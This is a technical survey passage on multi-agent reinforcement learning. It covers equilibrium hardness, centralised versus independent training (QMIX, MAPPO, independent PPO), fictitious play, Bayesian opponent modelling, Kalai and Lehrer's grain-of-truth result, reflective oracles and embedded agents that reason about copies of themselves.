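A hardness theorem shows that no algorithm efficiently solves every game of a certain kind, but it does not show that most such games, or any particular one, are hard. The games in the PPAD proofs have states that work like the gates of a circuit, and the combination lock needs a co-player designed around a secret. Foster and colleagues note that no-regret algorithms have helped produce some of the strongest programs for poker and Diplomacy. Diplomacy has seven players, so no general theorem guarantees that these methods will find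 a Nash equilibrium there.

Games in a tractable class can still require a lot of computation and data. Go is a two-agent zero-sum game, and polynomial-time methods can approximate equilibria in such games. But the running time of these methods grows with the number of states, and Go has about 10^170 legal positions. Bai and colleagues point out that the largest version of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing itself, trained on tens of millions of games.

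## When single-agent methods work anyway

AlphaGo Zero needed tens of millions of games, but it learned Go by playing against itself. Successes like this are the strongest argument against calling the difficulty fundamental. The hardness theorems concern worst cases, and in many of the games people train agents on, single-agent methods do about as well as methods designed for several agents. Much of this argument is right, but where single-agent methods succeed, some feature of the game or the training usually removes part of the return's dependence on π^-i. How far the success carries over to other settings depends on which part is removed.

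### One controller for every agent

The dependence on other agents' policies disappears if a single controller chooses everyone's actions, because π^-i is then part of the controller's own policy. If the agents also share one reward, the problem is a Markov decision process whose actions are the joint actions, and Blackwell's theorem applies. In the climbing game, the controller can try all nine joint actions and keep the one with a reward of 11, while separate learners get stuck at 7 or below.

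Garrido-Merchán warns that this reduction, although it preserves the optimal value, doesn't determine which of several optimal joint actions separate agents would pick. In the simple coordination game, a controller can choose either of the two joint actions worth 10, but separate agents may fail to coordinate on one.

The controller also needs every agent's observations at every step, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. With limited data, this growth can cancel the advantage of central control. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) compares independent Q-learning with central Q-learning, which keeps one table over the team's joint actions, in a predator-prey game on two grid sizes with the same training budget. The conclusions depended on how much of the table the agents had explored, and even the rule for breaking ties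 between equally valued actions could decide the comparison.

### Two-agent zero-sum games

In a two-agent zero-sum game the agent still doesn't know π^-i, but it can secure its equilibrium return without knowing it. Write J for the agent's return, so that the co-player's is −J, and suppose that (π, ρ) and (π', ρ') are both equilibria. Then

J(π, ρ) ≥ J(π', ρ) ≥ J(π', ρ').

The first step holds because π is a best response to ρ. The second holds because ρ' is the co-player's best response to π', so it minimizes J. Exchanging the two equilibria gives the reverse inequalities, so every equilibrium has the same value. The pair (π', ρ) has that value too, so agents from different training runs can be paired without losing value to mismatched conventions. An equilibrium policy also guarantees the agent at least this value against any co-player, since the equilibrium co-player is already the worst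 one it could face.

Equilibrium selection is therefore no longer a problem, but the agents must still reach an equilibrium. In matching pennies, gradient ascent spirals away from it. Averaging the agents' play over time helps. Suppose the agent keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, tails while its co-player keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, heads. In every round the loser could have won by switching, but over the whole cycle each side shows heads half the time, as at equilibrium.

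The same thing happens whenever both learners have low regret. Let u be the agent's average payoff over many rounds, let x̄ and ȳ be the average policies of the agent and the co-player, and suppose that neither side's average regret exceeds ε. No fixed policy would have earned the agent more than u + ε against what the co-player did, so the agent can earn at most u + ε against ȳ. By the same reasoning, the agent earns at least u − ε by playing x̄, whatever the co-player does. If they play x̄ and ȳ, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching alone, so the average policies approach an equilibrium as ε shrinks.

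This applies even to the naive learners that spiral outwards, provided they cut off updates at probabilities of 0 and 1. With η = 0.1 and the starting point used earlier, the standard regret bound for gradient ascent limits their average regrets after 1,000 steps to 0.056 and 0.055. Each learner's average probability of heads is then between 44% and 56%, although both probabilities still swing from one extreme to the other. In a game with many states, the agent has to average over whole policies, which it does by picking one of its past policies at random and keeping it for the episode.

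The proof needs both two agents and zero-sum rewards, because it uses the same number u to measure the agent's gain and the co-player's loss. In a general-sum game, the average payoffs can depend on how the agents' moves were correlated, and this correlation is lost if each agent plays its own average policy separately. Low regret then leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium. The same problem arises with three agents even if the rewards add to zero, because any two-agent game becomes a three-agent zero-sum game once we add a bystander who does nothing and receives minus the sum of the other two payoffs.

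Most designers deploy the final policy of a training run, not the average. A small bonus for randomising can make the final policy converge as well. In matching pennies, with x and y measuring each side's distance from a fair coin as before, give the agent an extra −τx²/2 and the co-player an extra −τy²/2. Each update now includes a pull towards zero, and the squared distance from equilibrium is multiplied at every step by

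(1 − ητ)² + η².

With η and τ both at 0.1, this is 0.9901, so the distance halves about every 139 steps instead of growing. In games where the equilibrium is not a 50-50 mix, the pull shifts the result somewhat, so the designer has to keep the pull small or reduce it over time.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used single-agent method that follows the gradient of the return in small steps, often includes a bonus of this kind. Rudolph and colleagues compared generic policy gradient methods such as PPO with three specialised families in their five large games. Fictitious play has each agent respond to the average of its opponent's past play, double oracle keeps adding best responses to a growing pool of policies, and counterfactual regret minimisation reduces regret separately at each decision point. Over more than 7,000 training runs, the specialised methods did not outperform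 the generic ones. This is strong evidence for the sceptical case, because researchers developed many of these specialised methods believing that naive self-play fails in adversarial games with hidden information.

### Potential games

In a Markov potential game, a single function Φ of the joint policy tracks every agent's incentives. Whenever one agent changes its policy and the others keep theirs,

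J^i(π'^i, π^-i) − J^i(π^i, π^-i) = Φ(π'^i, π^-i) − Φ(π^i, π^-i).

Common-payoff games are the simplest example, with Φ equal to the shared return. If the agents take turns improving, Φ rises with every change, so they can never return to an earlier joint policy. If they all follow their gradients at once, the joint update is gradient ascent on Φ, and small enough steps raise it each time. A co-player's step can still lower agent i's return, but the learners no longer cycle. They stop at a joint policy where no agent can improve by making a small change to its own policy. As long as play keeps reaching every state, this joint policy is a Nash equilibrium, because each agent then faces a Markov decision process in which a policy that no small change improves is optimal.

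Matching pennies has no such function. In the four-round cycle above, each switch raises the switching agent's payoff by 2, so Φ would have to be 8 higher when the agents return to where they started.

A single round of the prisoner's dilemma does have a potential, the function Φ = −p − q − pq from earlier, where p and q are the probabilities of cooperation. Starting from mutual cooperation, the first agent to defect gains 2 and the second gains 1. Φ rises from −3 to −1 and then to 0, while the sum of the payoffs falls from 6 to 5 and then to 2. A potential therefore makes learning settle, but not necessarily on a good outcome. In a common-payoff game, the best joint policy maximises Φ, but learners can still stop at a lower peak, such as the payoff of 7 in the climbing game.

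The prisoner's dilemma no longer has a potential function once it is repeated. With γ = 0.9 and rescaled returns, an agent that always cooperates and a co-player that plays tit-for-tat both get 3. If the agent switches to constant defection, it loses 1.6. If the co-player then also switches to constant defection, the co-player gains 0.1. The agent loses 1 by going back to cooperation, and the co-player then loses 2 by going back to tit-for-tat. Both are now playing their original strategies, so the changes would add up to 0 if a potential function existed, but they add up to −4.5. The convergence argument for the one-round game therefore doesn't extend to agents that can react to each other's past behaviour.

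### Centralised training with decentralised execution

Many practical systems use a compromise between one controller and separate learners. The agents train together in a simulator or laboratory, where the learning algorithm can use the full state and every agent's observations and actions. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution. A common version gives each agent its own policy but trains it with a centralised critic, which the designer discards afterwards.

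One purpose of the critic is credit assignment, which means working out which agent's action was responsible for a shared reward. Suppose two robots load a van. The team earns 10 if the second robot works, and 1 more if the first works. The second robot works half the time, at random. The first robot therefore receives 0 or 10 if it idles, and 1 or 11 if it works. The second robot's randomness adds noise with a standard deviation of 5, so the first robot needs about 200 trials of each action before its own contribution of 1 equals two standard errors. As *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) points out, an independent learner may receive a large team reward when it did nothing.

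A critic that takes both robots' actions as input can learn the four values 0, 1, 10 and 11 separately. It can then compare the value of the first robot's action with the average value over that robot's possible actions, holding the second robot's action fixed. If the first robot works half the time, working scores 11 − 10.5 = 0.5 when the second robot works and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 when it doesn't. Idling scores −0.5 in both cases, so the second robot's action no longer adds noise to the first robot's score. Some centralised critics can't do this because they take only the global state as input.

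These four values, like the payoffs in matching pennies, stay correct while the robots learn, but only because the task ends after one round. If a second round follows, each value also includes the second robot's expected contribution to that round, which rises from 5 to 9 if that robot learns to work 90% of the time.

A critic also doesn't select an equilibrium, for the same reason that joint-action learners did little better than independent ones. While the co-player plays b1 in the climbing game, even a perfect critic assigns a value of −30 to a0 and 7 to a1, so the agent's learning rule favors staying with a1.

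QMIX, another method for centralised training, has a related weakness. It learns separate action values for each agent and combines them into a team value that never falls when one of the separate values rises, so each agent can choose its own highest-valued action. But a0 is better than a1 if the co-player chooses b0 and worse if it chooses b1, and a single ranking can't express both. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, describe this failure as relative overgeneralisation, which commonly arises when agents must coordinate and are penalised if only some of them do.

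Centralised training also requires somebody with access to all the agents. Two firms with competing trading programs will not normally share their programs' observations or agree on a training schedule, and they have no common reward for a critic to estimate.

### Q-learning in repeated games

The best-known evidence that naive learners can succeed without a common reward comes from *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*. Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2008) built a testbed called MALT and used it to compare eleven algorithms in 600 two-agent repeated games. The games came from 13 families and had between two and ten actions per agent. Every algorithm played every algorithm, including itself, in every game, for 72,600 matches in total. Each match lasted 100,000 rounds, of which only the last 10,000 counted. Payoffs ranged from 0 to 1.

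Plain Q-learning had the highest average payoff, 0.714. The gradient method RVσ(t) earned 0.710, which was not significantly different, and both did significantly better than the other nine. Random play earned 0.480. RVσ(t) requires the whole payoff table and an equilibrium of the game, while Q-learning used only its own rewards. Q-learning also had the lowest average regret, despite having no regret guarantee. It was best or tied for best in 10 of the 13 families. Minimax-Q, which plans for the worst case, fell below the payoff it could have guaranteed in 28.9% of its runs, compared with 1.8% for Q-learning.

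Zawadzki and colleagues mostly took their parameter settings from earlier publications without tuning them. This may have favoured Q-learning, which has only three parameters, all easy to set. In 58.5% of the games, the single round had only one equilibrium, so equilibrium selection often didn't arise. The scoring probably helped as well, because it counted the last 10,000 rounds, and most matches had settled down by then. Even for GIGA-WoLF, the algorithm least likely to settle, 87% of matches were stable. So in most of the scored rounds, Q-learning faced a co-player that was no longer changing, which is the only case where its assumption is correct.

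The result still matters because the specialised algorithms had the same opportunity and did no better. But it covers a narrow kind of behaviour. Q-learning stored one value per action and no record of the previous round, so it could not learn a rule such as tit-for-tat. Zawadzki and colleagues note that none of their algorithms had a mechanism for punishing a co-player.

### PPO in cooperative games

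Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found something similar with neural networks. They tested independent PPO on 16 maps of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which a team of units fights an army controlled by the game's built-in program. Each agent's critic used only that agent's observations. On three difficult maps, independent PPO beat both QMIX and MAPPO, which is PPO with a centralised critic. It won 80% of its games on the corridor map, where the published figure for MAPPO was 0%.

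Centralisation explained little of that gap. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, tuned both versions and ran them on 23 maps. On corridor, independent PPO now won 98.4% of games and MAPPO 100%. With the better of two inputs for MAPPO's critic, the two methods were within four percentage points on every map but one. The exception was a battle of 27 units against 30, where MAPPO won 93.8% and independent PPO 69.5%.

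A larger difference appeared in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The maximum score is 25.

| Players | Independent PPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.00 | 23.89 |
| 3 | 23.25 | 23.77 |
| 4 | 22.52 | 23.57 |
| 5 | 20.75 | 23.04 |

Independent PPO is level with two players and falls further behind with each one added.

PPO's success seems to come partly from limiting how much each update changes the policy. Its objective stops rewarding a change once an action's probability has moved by a set proportion, which was 20% in the experiments of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues. For example, if an action has probability 0.5, raising it above 0.6 brings no further gain in the objective until the agent collects new data. If all the agents learn like this, π^-i changes slowly. When they removed the limit, performance was poor on all six maps they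 tried, and a lower learning rate did not make up for it. They suggest that the limit suppresses the updates that would most damage the other agents' learning. This explanation fits the results, though they did not measure non-stationarity directly.

They also suggest that the maps are easier than they look because the agents act many times in sequence. In the climbing game, if the co-player saw the agent choose a0 before choosing its own action, it would choose b0 and both would get 11. Agents in a long battle have many chances to respond to each other this way, which a single simultaneous choice doesn't allow.

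The agents in both studies were only partly independent. They shared a reward and nearly always shared network weights, in which case an agent's teammates ran the same policy on different observations, and all of them changed together. The opposing army didn't learn.

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, trained independent PPO and MAPPO without shared weights on 37 cooperative scenarios to test whether the tasks are as hard as the theory allows. Team planning is hard when agents need their whole history, yet agents with memory did significantly better than agents without it in only 16 scenarios. Memory helped in all 15 StarCraft-style battles and simple navigation and communication tasks, but in only one of the other 22 scenarios. Good scores on such benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a method can handle the hard cases.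 However, the test's results depend on the algorithm. Memory gave no significant benefit in Hanabi, a game built around hidden information, because these agents failed to use their memory well.

Other recent comparisons have no consistent winner. *TABX* (2026) reports that independent PPO beat MAPPO in three of its simulated battle scenarios. In *CoRe-MARL* (2026), where agents redistribute resources among service centres, MAPPO finished with an average reward of −5.68 and independent PPO with −17.81. The practical difference looks smaller, since MAPPO's final policy provided 11.4% more service.

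Centralised training does not solve the hardest cooperative tasks either. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested eleven methods that use it. Three of them scored 280 or more in one Overcooked kitchen, but none averaged more than 0.13 after 100 million steps in another, where the cooks must move around a ring without blocking each other. They did not test independent learners, so their results do not show whether centralised training works better than independent learning on these tasks.

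### Separately trained agents with different interests

In nearly all of these successes, the agents have either a common reward or exactly opposed rewards, and one designer trains them all with the same method. Each study that relaxes one of these conditions keeps others.

In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025), independently trained PPO agents did well with teammates they had not trained with. The proposed explanation is that non-stationarity, usually seen as a problem, helped because the teammates kept changing during training, so an agent could not learn to rely on one partner's habits. Deliberately rotating the teammates gave comparable results but took three times as long, and agents that shared one policy did poorly. These results come from a single cooperative environment with large random differences in reward between episodes. Training together can also have the opposite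 effect, as it did for the Overcooked V2 agents described earlier, which failed with partners from other training runs.

*Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) relaxes the assumption about rewards. Its 20 environments model relationships in which agents both cooperate and compete, such as joint ventures and shared software platforms. Pant and Yu trained 16 algorithms, some independent and some with centralised training, in each environment under private, partly shared and fully cooperative rewards. They designed the study to show how the ranking of the algorithms depends on the balance between cooperation and competition. However, they compared training methods and did not compare agents that different parties trained and then brought together.

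MALT comes closest to the missing case because it combined general-sum games with co-players that used different algorithms. One of its eleven algorithms, called "determined", did not learn. It picked the single-round equilibrium that was best for itself and kept playing its part, much like the bullies in Stone's example. Against Q-learning, no algorithm earned significantly more than "determined", and against RVσ(t) it was the single best choice. Those two were the most successful learners, but because they adapted to whatever they faced, a co-player could do at least as well against them by not adapting.

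## Choosing a policy by predicting the other agents

Q-learning did well in MALT without estimating what its co-player would do. An agent can instead estimate its co-players' policies, π^-i, from their past actions and choose a best response to the estimate. Lin and colleagues describe this approach, opponent modelling, as a function that takes the history of play and returns an estimated policy for every co-player. How well it works depends on which policies the estimate can represent, and a co-player that is also adapting is the hardest to represent.

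### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, a simple method from the early 1950s, the agent counts how often its co-player has taken each action, treats the proportions as the co-player's policy, and plays a best response to them. Suppose the agent wins matching pennies when the coins match, and its co-player has shown heads in 60 of 100 rounds. The agent then assumes a 60% chance of heads and shows heads. The method assumes that the co-player draws its action from the same distribution in every round. If it does, the proportions converge to its policy, and the agent ends up playing a best response.

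When both agents use fictitious play, the assumption is false for both. In two-agent zero-sum games this does little lasting harm, because the proportions still approach an equilibrium even though the actions keep cycling. In the simple coordination game, where both agents earn 10 if their choices correspond and 0 otherwise, the agents can fail to coordinate forever. Suppose the agent starts with imaginary counts of 1 for b0 and 0.5 for b1, while its co-player starts with 0.5 for a0 and 1 for a1. In the first round the agent plays a0, the co-player plays b1, and both get 0. The agent's counts are now 1 and 1.5, and the co-player's are 1.5 and 1, so both switch actions and get 0 again. They keep switching at the same time and earn 0 in every round. Each agent's proportions approach one half. Randomising in those proportions is an equilibrium and would earn each agent 5 per round on average.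 The alternation is obvious after a few rounds, but fictitious play misses it because counts don't record the order of actions.

Counts of the co-player's past actions also leave out how it reacts to the agent's actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is the best response in a single round, however often the co-player has cooperated, so fictitious play defects forever. Against tit-for-tat with γ = 0.9, it earns 1.4 instead of the 3 it would earn by always cooperating.

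### Bayesian updating over possible co-players

A Bayesian agent starts with a list of complete policies that the co-player might be using and gives each a prior probability, or weight. After every round it updates the weights by Bayes' rule:

new weight of a policy = old weight × probability the policy gave to the observed action, divided by the sum of these products over the list.

The agent then chooses the policy with the highest expected return under its current weights, taking into account what it will learn later. Since the policies on the list can depend on the history, the agent can also predict how the other agents will react to its actions.

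Suppose that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma the co-player plays tit-for-tat with probability w and otherwise always defects. With γ = 0.9 and rescaled returns, the best the agent can do after each opening move is:

| | Co-player plays tit-for-tat | Co-player always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates first** | 3 | 0.9 |
| **Agent defects first** | 2.93 | 1 |

The co-player's first move reveals which policy it has, so the agent can reply optimally from the second round on and is uncertain only when choosing its own first move. Cooperating first earns 3w + 0.9(1 − w) on average, and defecting first earns 2.93w + (1 − w). Cooperation is the better first move only if w exceeds 10/17, or about 0.59.

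The threshold was 1/17 when the agent had to commit to tit-for-tat or constant defection for the whole game. It is ten times higher here because the agent can change course after one round. Defecting in the first round against tit-for-tat now lowers its return by only 0.07, whereas constant defection lowered it by 1.6.

The method becomes less reliable if the co-player's policy is not on the list. Suppose both listed policies take the wrong action 1% of the time, and the agent starts with w = 0.5. It defects first and sees the co-player defect too, which lowers the weight of tit-for-tat to 0.01. The agent could cooperate once to test whether the co-player reciprocates. It must choose its next move before it sees the reply, so its best plan is to defect in that round and cooperate again only if the co-player cooperated. Ignoring further mistakes, this plan earns 2.64 against tit-for-tat and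 0.9 against constant defection, while continued defection earns 1 against either. The test therefore raises the expected return only if tit-for-tat has a weight above about 0.058, so the agent keeps defecting. Both listed policies then defect with the same probability, and nothing the co-player does can change the weights. The agent therefore cannot detect a co-player that defected at first but has since learned to reciprocate.

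One remedy is to include learners in the list of policies the co-player might be using. A learning rule maps the history of play to a next action, so it is a policy of the repeated game, and Bayes' rule does not require the co-player's behaviour to stay the same over time. But a learner's behaviour depends on what it has learned about the agent, so the right list is much harder to write down.

### A policy with memory, trained against many co-players

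An agent can also learn to make these inferences without an explicit list. Its policy is a neural network with memory, such as a recurrent network, that receives both players' past actions. At the start of each training episode, the designer draws a co-player from a population without telling the agent which one. The two play many rounds, and an ordinary reinforcement learning method adjusts the network to raise the return over the whole episode. Lin and colleagues point out that memory is useful even when the agent sees the entire state, because the state does not reveal the co-players' policies.

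If the population is fixed, this is a single-agent problem in which the co-player's identity is a hidden part of the state. The best policy with memory is then the Bayesian best response, with the population's proportions as the prior. If 70% of the training co-players play tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, a fully trained network opens with cooperation, but it opens with defection if only half play tit-for-tat. After training, the network's parameters stay fixed, so it adapts to each co-player only through its memory.

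The population can include learners that update their policies during the episode, and the network can then learn to predict those updates. Its predictions become unreliable for kinds of learners that were not in training. They also become outdated if the co-players are training against the network at the same time, because their policies change in response to the network's. This joint training can also lead to cooperation because of how the agents influence each other. Even with a fixed population, learning can be exponentially slow if the co-players' behavior depends on the history in complicated ways, as in the combination lock example.

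### My prediction of you includes your prediction of me

If the co-player is also predicting the agent, the agent's model of the co-player has to contain the co-player's model of the agent, which contains the agent's model of the co-player, and so on. In matching pennies, the agent's choice depends on the level at which this reasoning stops. If the co-player shows heads, the agent should show heads. A co-player that predicts this shows tails, an agent that predicts that shows tails, and a co-player that predicts that shows heads again.

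Two Bayesian agents with the short list above run into the same difficulty, because neither agent's actual policy is on the other's list. Suppose each believes the other either plays tit-for-tat or always defects, but one gives tit-for-tat a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.3. The first opens with cooperation and the second with defection. The first agent concludes that its co-player always defects, so it defects in the second round. The second concludes that its co-player plays tit-for-tat, so it cooperates in the second round to restore cooperation. The first agent now observes a cooperative move that has probability zero under the only policy left on its list, so updating by Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero.

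Adding the missing policies does not solve the problem, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains. If the first agent adds the second's policy to its list, its best response may change to a policy that the second agent has not listed. If the second agent then adds that policy, its best response may change too. The lists have to be a fixed point, meaning that they already contain the best responses of the agents that use them.

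### The grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied agents whose lists do have this property. Each agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give positive probability, however small, to the policies the other agents actually use. The agents play a repeated game, observe all past actions, know their own payoffs, and choose best responses to their beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer showed that these agents eventually predict future play accurately and that their behaviour comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

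The first part of the argument limits how often the agent can predict badly. Suppose the co-player's true policy is deterministic and the agent gives it a prior probability of 1/1000. Then the probability the agent gives in advance to the co-player's actual sequence of moves is always at least 1/1000. This probability is the product of the probabilities the agent gives to the actual move in each round. If ten of those were below one half, the product would be below 1/1024, which is less than 1/1000. So the agent can give the actual move a probability below one half in at most nine rounds, however long the game lasts. A similar bound holds for policies that randomise, and even for a co-player that is learning.

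Agents can predict each other's actions accurately without being in a Nash equilibrium, because their predictions are tested only against what actually happens. Suppose two agents always cooperate, each because it believes the other plays grim trigger and would punish a defection forever. Both are wrong, since neither would punish a defection, and either could earn 5 in every round by defecting. But they never find out, because neither defects. Kalai and Lehrer call this a subjective equilibrium: each agent plays a best response to its beliefs, and nothing it observes contradicts them. They prove that in repeated games of this kind, every subjective equilibrium produces the same course of play as some Nash equilibrium. In this example, it is the equilibrium in which both agents actually play grim trigger.

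The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the agents reach. Suppose two agents have the short list above and the same prior w. If w is above 10/17, both open with cooperation, each concludes that the other is playing tit-for-tat, and they cooperate forever, for a return of 3 each. If w is below 10/17, both open with defection and defect forever, for a return of 1 each. In both cases their predictions are correct from the second round on, even though neither agent's policy is on the other's list, because a listed policy would have produced the same actions. Their returns therefore depend entirely on their initial beliefs.

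### Why the condition is hard to meet

A long list of policies does not guarantee a grain of truth, as matching pennies shows. Suppose both agents use deterministic policies, and each policy is on the other agent's list. By Kalai and Lehrer's argument, each agent eventually predicts the other's next coin almost perfectly. Either agent could then win the next round and secure an average of 0 afterwards by flipping a fair coin, so both must expect a positive return. This is impossible, because their predictions are accurate and their returns add up to zero. At least one of the policies must therefore be missing from the other agent's list, however long the lists are.

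The economist John Nachbar proved much more general results of this kind in 1997 and 2005. In a large class of repeated games between two agents, the agents' beliefs cannot meet three requirements at once. First, the agents must learn to predict play whenever each uses a policy that the other considers possible. Second, each must consider a sufficiently varied set of policies possible. Third, these sets must include the best responses that the agents will in fact choose. If the first two requirements hold, the third fails, and an agent with such varied beliefs does not anticipate any of its co-player's best responses.

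In matching pennies, two agents can predict each other correctly by randomising, since an agent that expects the other to flip a fair coin is willing to flip one too. But an agent is willing to randomise only if it expects both of its actions to be exactly equally good. If the payoffs differ from the standard ones by small amounts that the other agent doesn't know, an exact tie would be a coincidence. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved that in some games with uncertain payoffs, perfectly rational agents cannot learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. When an agent acts on its prediction, the other agent sees the action and may change its next move, which makes the prediction wrong. A positive fraction of the time, the predicted probability of some action is far from its true probability.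 Kalai and Lehrer's theorem still holds in such games, but its condition cannot be met.

### Reflective oracles

The fixed point does exist if the agents may use a device that no computer can fully implement. The starting point is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI gives positive prior probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate, with more weight for shorter programs, and then plans optimally. But AIXI itself is not computable, so its prior leaves out any environment that contains a second AIXI. Two AIXI agents that interact therefore have no grain of truth.

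In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it could not compute. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with a probability greater than p?", where the program may consult the same oracle. A program could query the oracle about whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, and then do the opposite, so either definite answer would be wrong. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random when the probability is exactly p. Here the oracle answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 half the time, which is consistent with a random answer.

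This is the equilibrium of matching pennies in another form. More generally, *Reflective Oracles* (2015) shows that agents can use such an oracle to find Nash equilibria of any finite one-round game. Conversely, for suitable finite sets of questions, one can construct a game whose Nash equilibria give the oracle's answers.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses this oracle to build a list of every environment that a program with access to the oracle can produce. A Bayesian agent that plans its best response over this list is itself such a program, so the list also includes environments that contain the agent. If the agents do not know the game, a Bayesian agent may still play badly forever, because it may never try the action that would correct its beliefs. An agent can avoid this with Thompson sampling, in which it draws one environment at random according to its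 current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Agents that do this come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that they need not cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, since mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the results to all computable games and shows that the strategies can be limit-computable: a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right answer, although in general it cannot determine when a guess is close enough. Unlike Foster and Young's agents, which have only a record of each other's actions, these agents also need to consult a shared oracle whose answers are already consistent with one another.

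### Agents that also predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues describe an embedded Bayesian agent that has beliefs about whole universes, each specifying both how the environment responds and how the agent itself behaves. The agent therefore predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and uses both to update the weight it gives each universe. An ordinary Bayesian agent has beliefs about its environment, including its co-players, but treats its own policy as something separate that it is free to choose.

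To choose an action, the agent considers each possible action a, gives more weight to universes in which it would take a, and predicts what follows. If the agent's policy and its co-player's are independent under the prior, this reweighting makes no difference, and the agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent. If the prior links them, the agent's own action is evidence about what the co-player is doing at the same moment.

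Meulemans and colleagues measure the link between an agent's policy and its environment by dividing the prior weight of a universe, which consists of both, by the product of their separate weights. The logarithm of this ratio is the degree of functional similarity. For example, suppose there are two equally likely policies, and the agent assigns probability α to its co-player being a copy of itself and 1 − α to the co-player's policy being drawn independently. The ratio for a matching pair of policies is 1 + α. Its base-2 logarithm is 0 if α is 0 and one bit if α is 1.

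In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a certain copy, an agent that reasons in this way expects 3 from cooperation and 1 from defection, so it cooperates. Suppose instead that the co-player is a copy with probability α and otherwise cooperates with probability q. Cooperation is better if

3α + 3q(1 − α) > α + (1 + 4q)(1 − α),

which means that α must exceed (1 + q)/(3 + q). The threshold lies between one third and one half.

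Agents can also infer during play that they are copies. Meulemans and colleagues work through a repeated version in which the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each agent considers only the current round's payoff. The threshold is then one half for every q. Suppose two identical agents each start with α = 0.2, so both defect. Their moves match in every round, which is evidence that they are copies. Let m be the probability that an independently drawn policy would have defected in every round so far. The odds of a copy are then 0.2 to 0.8m, so a copy becomes more likely than not once m falls below one quarter. Both agents cooperate from that round on. If policies that always defect have at least a quarter of the prior weight, m never falls below one quarter and the agents defect forever.

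Both outcomes are subjective embedded equilibria. Each agent's policy is a best response to its beliefs about the universe, including any link between its own action and the others', and what happens in play does not contradict those beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents in repeated games come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth and rule out no finite history. If all the agents also have the same beliefs, they approach an embedded equilibrium, in which a shared account of how the agents are related determines what would happen if an agent deviated. Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium under a suitable account, but some embedded equilibria, such as mutual cooperation in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, are not Nash equilibria.

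Outside repeated games with known payoffs, the subjective concept excludes very little. Meulemans and colleagues prove that every deterministic joint policy is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some choice of beliefs. The same is true of ordinary subjective equilibria. For instance, an agent that believes any change to its behaviour would be catastrophic will never change it, and so will never learn otherwise.

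### The causal objection

Causal decision theory holds that an agent should judge an action only by its effects. The two copies choose separately, so neither choice affects the other. Defection is then dominant, as in any single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and the agent should defect. A causal decision theorist can accept that the copy will probably do the same, and regard this as bad news that the agent cannot change. Evidential decision theory, which the embedded agents follow, recommends the action that the agent would be most pleased to learn it had taken.

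Meulemans and colleagues reply that the causal theory is right for an agent outside the system it models, because its action is an intervention on that system. But an embedded agent's deliberation is part of the universe it is predicting, so treating its choice as an outside intervention would discard evidence, make its predictions less accurate, and earn it 1 when it could have earned 3. They also note that machine learning models usually estimate conditional probabilities, which suit the evidential theory, and do not easily represent interventions.

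The objector does not deny the reply's point that an agent should use its own behaviour to predict a copy's behaviour. The dispute is about whether the prediction may count as a reason to cooperate. One of the paper's examples helps the objector. An ordinary Bayesian agent can learn to cooperate in the same way if it believes that its environment copies each of its moves, a belief that Meulemans and colleagues call causally incorrect. However, two agents that both reason evidentially earn more against each other than two that both reason causally. Mutual cooperation in a single round has an exploitability of 2, but this is calculated by holding the co-player's policy fixed while the agent changes its own, and the two sides disagree about that assumption.

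The prior matters more in practice than this dispute, since it determines whether the agents come to expect a copy. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α on grounds of simplicity, because the description of a universe with two identical agents is about half as long as that of a universe with two different agents of similar complexity. They also prove that a prior which favours short programs always links the agent's policy to its environment to some degree.

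### What is proved and what can be built

The convergence results are proven, and so is the existence of a set of universes that satisfies their main condition. Meulemans and colleagues construct such sets in two ways, one with reflective oracles and the other with a new device, the reflective universal inductor. The inductor answers queries about the agents' own predictions instead of about arbitrary programs. It is closer to the standard theory of prediction, but all agents that use it must have the same prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

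Nobody can run either version, because the agents are not computable. A practical approximation would use a neural network trained to predict sequences of actions and observations, but Meulemans and colleagues expect that it would usually violate the grain-of-truth condition. They leave open whether performance would then decline gradually or collapse. Their agents also depend on sharing one oracle, which in effect makes their predictions consistent before they meet. Agents that two companies train separately have no shared oracle.

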